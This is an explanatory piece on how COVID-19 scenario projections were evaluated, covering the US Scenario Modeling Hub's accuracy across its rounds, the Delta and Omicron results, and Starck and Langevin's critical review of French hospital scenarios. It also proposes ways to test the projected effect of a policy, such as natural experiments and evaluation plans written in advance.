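The evaluators first checked the scenarios themselves. Each round had two axes, 28 in total, and they could test 19. The real value fell between the scenario levels on 14 of those. The evaluators counted an axis of weekly vaccine coverage as a success if the real value fell between the levels in at least half of the weeks, so Round 3 passed with 54%. Both levels of vaccine coverage were too low in Round 7 and too high in Round 16.

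Three of the nine axes that couldn't be tested were about restrictions. The evaluators found no data on compliance that matched these scenarios closely enough, so nobody knows whether the hub's assumptions about social distancing were realistic. Four of the other untested axes involved variants' ability to evade immunity, and in two rounds the second axis wasn't meant to bracket anything.

In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't included took over before the projections ended. This happened an average of 22 weeks into the projection (median 16 weeks). The evaluators counted a variant as having taken over once it exceeded half of infections nationally, so by then it would already have been affecting the numbers for some time.

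They excluded the weeks after each takeover and then scored whichever scenario was closest to reality, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them. These were the results for the hub's combined projection, with error measured by the weighted interval score:

| Outcome | Inside the 95% interval | Error against a naive model | Error against four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 46% lower | 48% higher |
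| Hospital admissions | 80% | 39% lower | 41% higher |
| Deaths | 78% | 58% lower | 104% higher |

The combined projection's intervals were too narrow, but those of individual models were far worse. A typical model's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 40% to 42% of the time. The combined projection also ranked among the best three in 39 of 42 comparisons.

The naive model, which assumes no change, is easy to beat over several months. The four-week forecasts from the separate Forecast Hub were a much harder comparison because forecasters could use more recent data. For the twentieth week of a projection, they could use data up to the sixteenth week, while the scenario modellers had data only up to the start. However, the evaluators chose the best-matching scenarios after seeing what happened, which gave the projections an advantage the forecasts lacked.

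If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons. The evaluators think the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, for example when a model error and a scenario error cancelled out.

The projections were also poor at showing when the epidemic would grow. For each week and place, the evaluators recorded whether numbers had risen, fallen or stayed flat compared with two weeks earlier. The median projection matched the real trend 43% of the time, as often as the four-week forecasts did, compared with 33% for random guessing. But when numbers rose, the median projection showed an increase only 24% of the time. It showed a decrease 23% of the time and a flat trend the rest of the time.

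Part of the problem may be the use of medians, which can flatten waves that come at different times in different simulations. When the evaluators instead used a curve near the top of the projected range, they identified 46% of increases, but most of the increases the curve showed were false alarms. A hospital deciding which month to cancel surgery shouldn't rely on a projection made six months earlier.

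### Delta and Omicron

The hub's worst results were for the Delta wave in the summer of 2021. The scenario values for Delta's transmissibility bracketed later estimates in both Round 6 and Round 7, and Round 6 also bracketed vaccine coverage, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. The evaluators suggest that protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people had relaxed when cases were low in early summer. The scenarios didn't vary any of these factors, so bracketing the ones they did vary wasn't enough to make the projections accurate.

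The Omicron rounds of the following winter went much better. The assumptions on all four axes bracketed the later estimates, and the projections followed the weekly course of the epidemic closely for three months. For cases and hospital admissions, they were more accurate than the four-week forecasts. The evaluators aren't sure why. Early data from South Africa helped, behaviour was fairly stable, and Omicron infected so many people with existing immunity that differences in immunity between places mattered less.

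In Round 13, which covered the period after the first Omicron wave, the projections were poor even though the assumptions about fading immunity agreed with later research. Some models gave very different results depending on the shape of the decline in immunity, even with the same average duration of protection. The projections in the last three rounds included later waves and were roughly right about their size, but were less accurate about their timing.

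*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ten of the rounds by combining all four scenarios in each round into one projection, rather than choosing the closest scenario afterwards. The combined projections' intervals were generally well calibrated, except in the two early Delta rounds, when even the pessimistic scenarios were too low. For deaths, the combined projections typically had 6% to 13% less error than a naive forecast updated weekly.

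Comparing the scenarios' combined projections with what happened is a good way to find out whether the set covered the actual outcome. It can't show whether any single scenario was accurate, and Bay and colleagues advise leaving out counterfactuals that nobody expects to occur. Because the comparison averages over any policies in the scenarios, it can't be used to check what those policies would achieve.

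### Testing the difference between scenarios

The biggest gap in the hub's evaluation is that it didn't test the difference between scenarios, as its researchers acknowledge. An official deciding whether to offer boosters relies on that difference more than on either total. Suppose two models project hospital admissions with and without a booster campaign:

| | Without boosters | With boosters | Prevented |
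|---|---|---|---|
| What would really happen | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Model A | 13,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| Model B | 8,500 | 8,000 | 500 |

If the campaign goes ahead, hospitals admit 8,000 people. Model B's projection matches that number much better than Model A's, but only Model A estimated the campaign's benefit correctly. Its errors in the two scenarios are equal, so they cancel when the official subtracts one projection from the other. Bay and colleagues similarly argue that an estimate of the share of deaths prevented can be useful even if the projections don't follow the epidemic accurately. That is possible, but someone still has to show that the estimate is right.

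Differences between models can easily be larger than the effect of a policy. Sherratt (2024) recalls in *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* that results in ECDC's Scenario Hub varied more between models than between scenarios. When this happens, scoring the projected totals mostly shows which models started from the right overall level.

Variation between places is one of several kinds of evidence that could directly test the projected difference between scenarios, but the comparison is only as reliable as the adjustment for other differences between those places. In the vaccine coverage example, the model projects 15,000 admissions at 30% coverage and 10,000 at 50%, a fall of 250 for each percentage point. The states' records show a fall of 300 per point, which would mean the model slightly understates the benefit if the vaccine caused the whole fall. If the vaccine caused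 only 100 of the 300, the model overstates the benefit by a lot.

Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the epidemic determines who gets a policy, reduce this problem. Suppose a government offers boosters from the age of 50. People aged 49 and 51 are otherwise very similar, so if hospitals admit 60 out of every 100,000 people just below the cut-off and 51 just above it, the offer reduced admissions by about 15%. If half of those eligible took the booster, it reduced risk by about 30% among those who took it, and a model that assumed 60% overestimated the booster's effect.

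However, people on both sides of the cut-off can catch the virus from the same people, so this comparison can't show how much the campaign reduced transmission. To measure that, evaluators would need to compare whole places with different policies. If a court reopened restaurants in one state for constitutional reasons while a similar neighbour kept them closed, they could compare the two states' later growth in infections with the model's projections.

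It is also useful to rerun the model with the policy actually adopted, especially if the policy changed partway through. Suppose a model from 1 October matches the growth of infections that month, and the government closes restaurants on 1 November. When the modellers add only the closure to the old model, it projects much faster growth than the country records. Either the model understates the effect of closing restaurants or people became more cautious at the same time. If the model also overestimates growth in 20 places that closed restaurants on different dates, general caution becomes a less likely explanation, unless people in each place were reacting to the same rise in infections as their government.

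Modellers can also check their simulations while an epidemic is under way. Sherratt gave less weight to simulations in the European hub as they departed from incoming data, which made the combined projection narrower and more accurate. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to projections for two American flu seasons. The method improved on the original projections and identified the most likely scenario early in each season. This can help officials work out which scenario is unfolding, but it is weaker evidence about policy, because a simulation can match the data even when its assumptions about both the virus and the vaccine are wrong.

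### French hospital scenarios

The most critical evaluation of COVID-19 scenarios comes from two independent researchers, Starck and Langevin (2023). For *Retrospective analysis of COVID-19 hospitalization modelling scenarios which guided policy response in France*, they looked for every report with scenarios from two French modelling teams, at the Pasteur Institute and the EPIcx laboratory, whose work had informed the government's scientific council.

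Starck and Langevin found 37 reports. They excluded 13 because conditions such as restrictions, variants or vaccination had turned out differently from the scenarios, and eight because they were unavailable, repeated earlier results or had assumptions too uncertain to check. Of the remaining 16, two covered only cases and four covered only regions. This left ten reports on national hospital admissions or intensive care, nine of them from the Pasteur Institute. The modellers hadn't published their data, so Starck and Langevin read the numbers off the charts.

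The lowest curve in each report was called the best case and the highest the worst case. The actual numbers were below the best case in six reports, between the two cases in three, and above the worst case in one. The three reports where the actual numbers fell between the two cases were all updates of reports from a few weeks earlier.

After a month, the middle scenario was typically wrong by about a third of the first wave's peak. The worst case for intensive care was typically wrong by nearly 6,000 beds, when the most France had ever needed was about 7,000. The ranges were also often very wide. In the report of 26 July 2021, the projected peak in daily hospital admissions ranged from 1,000 to 4,000, and the real peak was about half the best case. An update ten days later roughly halved the projections, and its best case matched the real numbers.

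Starck and Langevin point out that restrictions also do harm, in reply to people who defend high projections as a precaution. If economists exaggerated that harm for the same reason, ministers would have two inflated estimates and could not use them to judge whether restrictions would do more harm than good.

The study shows that the published French ranges were a poor guide to hospital demand, but gives weaker evidence that the models were biased. Ten reports is a small sample, and several covered the same wave. The modellers may also have included some of the highest curves to test their assumptions, not because they thought those curves were likely.

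The exclusions may also have biased the result. Governments tend to add restrictions when infections grow as fast as modellers feared, and the study excluded reports if new restrictions invalidated their scenarios. Reports that came before a milder wave were therefore more likely to be included. The study also leaves out the report of 26 October 2020, which came two days before France's second lockdown and was probably one of the most important to evaluate.

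Projections erred in different directions in different countries. The American hub's Delta projections from the summer of 2021 were too low, while those in the French report from late July were too high.

Starck and Langevin offer two explanations for the high projections. The models may have exaggerated how fast the virus would spread, in which case they would also exaggerate the number of people that a lockdown saved. Or the modellers may have modelled the virus correctly but underestimated how well restrictions worked, in which case they would understate the benefit of a lockdown. As with Model A and Model B, comparing total admissions with the projections can't show which explanation is right.

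### Can anyone prove a scenario wrong?

When a projection misses, the modeller can say that its conditions didn't hold. This can be hard to check, as it was for a French report from January 2022. The modellers later wrote that the Omicron wave had been close to their scenario in which people reduced their contacts by 20%. Starck and Langevin point out that nobody had measured contacts well enough to test this, and that Google's data on people's movements showed no major change. It is therefore unclear whether people had been more careful, as the scenario assumed, or the model was too pessimistic.

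Modellers can also avoid a bad result by choosing which projections to check. Starck and Langevin found that modellers had publicly checked four of the 16 reports whose conditions held, and that the checked reports were more accurate than the rest. They say that in one check the modellers compared the real numbers with a curve that wasn't in the original report, and in another they showed only the scenarios with high vaccine effectiveness. Starck and Langevin want independent teams to check every eligible scenario, with the data made public.

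Modellers disagree about how far scenario projections should be judged against observed data. Runge and colleagues consider a scenario well designed if it answers the decision-maker's question, even if its conditions never occur. They regard designing scenarios that can be evaluated as good practice but not a requirement. Sherratt is stricter and considers it fair to compare any model with the data if it projects something observable.

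Gerlee and colleagues propose judging each scenario by a measure that suits its purpose. For a booster decision, the measure would be the difference between scenarios. For hospital planning, it might be whether the projected range included the actual peak. By this standard, a "flatten the curve" chart succeeds if it persuades people to keep their distance. That is a reasonable test of persuasion, but a chart with invented numbers could pass it. Officials who use the same chart to choose a policy also need to know whether the projected effect of distancing was right.

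Deciding how to check a projection before anyone knows the result is the best protection against excuses. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing an evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can adjust the rules later to improve a model's score. Medicine has a precedent in the advance registration of clinical trials. Starck and Langevin cite research in which the share of trials reporting a benefit fell from about 60% to 10% after registration became compulsory, although other changes may have contributed.

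The plan also affects the design. Evaluators need conditions that they can measure, preferably on a scale, so "60% of adults vaccinated" is better than "high uptake". They need places that differ enough to compare, and if a scenario varies two things at once, they need enough data to separate the effects. For a booster campaign, the modellers could commit to the following before the winter:

- They will check total hospital admissions in each state from September to March, using a named dataset in its final version.
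- They will deposit the model's code now, and an outside team will rerun it with each state's real booster coverage.
- The outside team will estimate the campaign's effect from differences between states, adjusting for a list of factors written in advance.
- If the projected reduction in admissions is 10% to 25% and the outside estimate clearly falls outside that range, the projection has failed.

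The plan should also classify assumptions shared by every scenario, such as how quickly protection fades, as either part of the model or conditions of the scenarios. For the hub's Delta rounds, this would have settled in advance whether a wrong assumption about fading protection counted as a failure of the models or as a scenario condition that hadn't held.

Some useful scenarios will remain almost impossible to check, such as Imperial's do-nothing projection of 510,000 British deaths. Evaluators can still test parts of them, such as the share of infected people who die and how fast infections grew before anyone reacted. Modellers who publish a scenario like this should say in advance which parts evaluators will be able to check.
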